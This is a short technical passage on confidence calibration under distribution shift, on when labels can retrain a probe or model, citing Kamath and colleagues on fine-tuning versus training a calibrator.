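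If the ranking has failed on the new subject, using a few hundred labels to fit a map or set a threshold can't restore it. The labels would have to be used to train a new signal, such as the refitted probe in TAPS, or the model itself. Kamath and colleagues found that training the model further worked better than training the calibrator when the labeled examples came from the test dataset, but worse when they came from another dataset.
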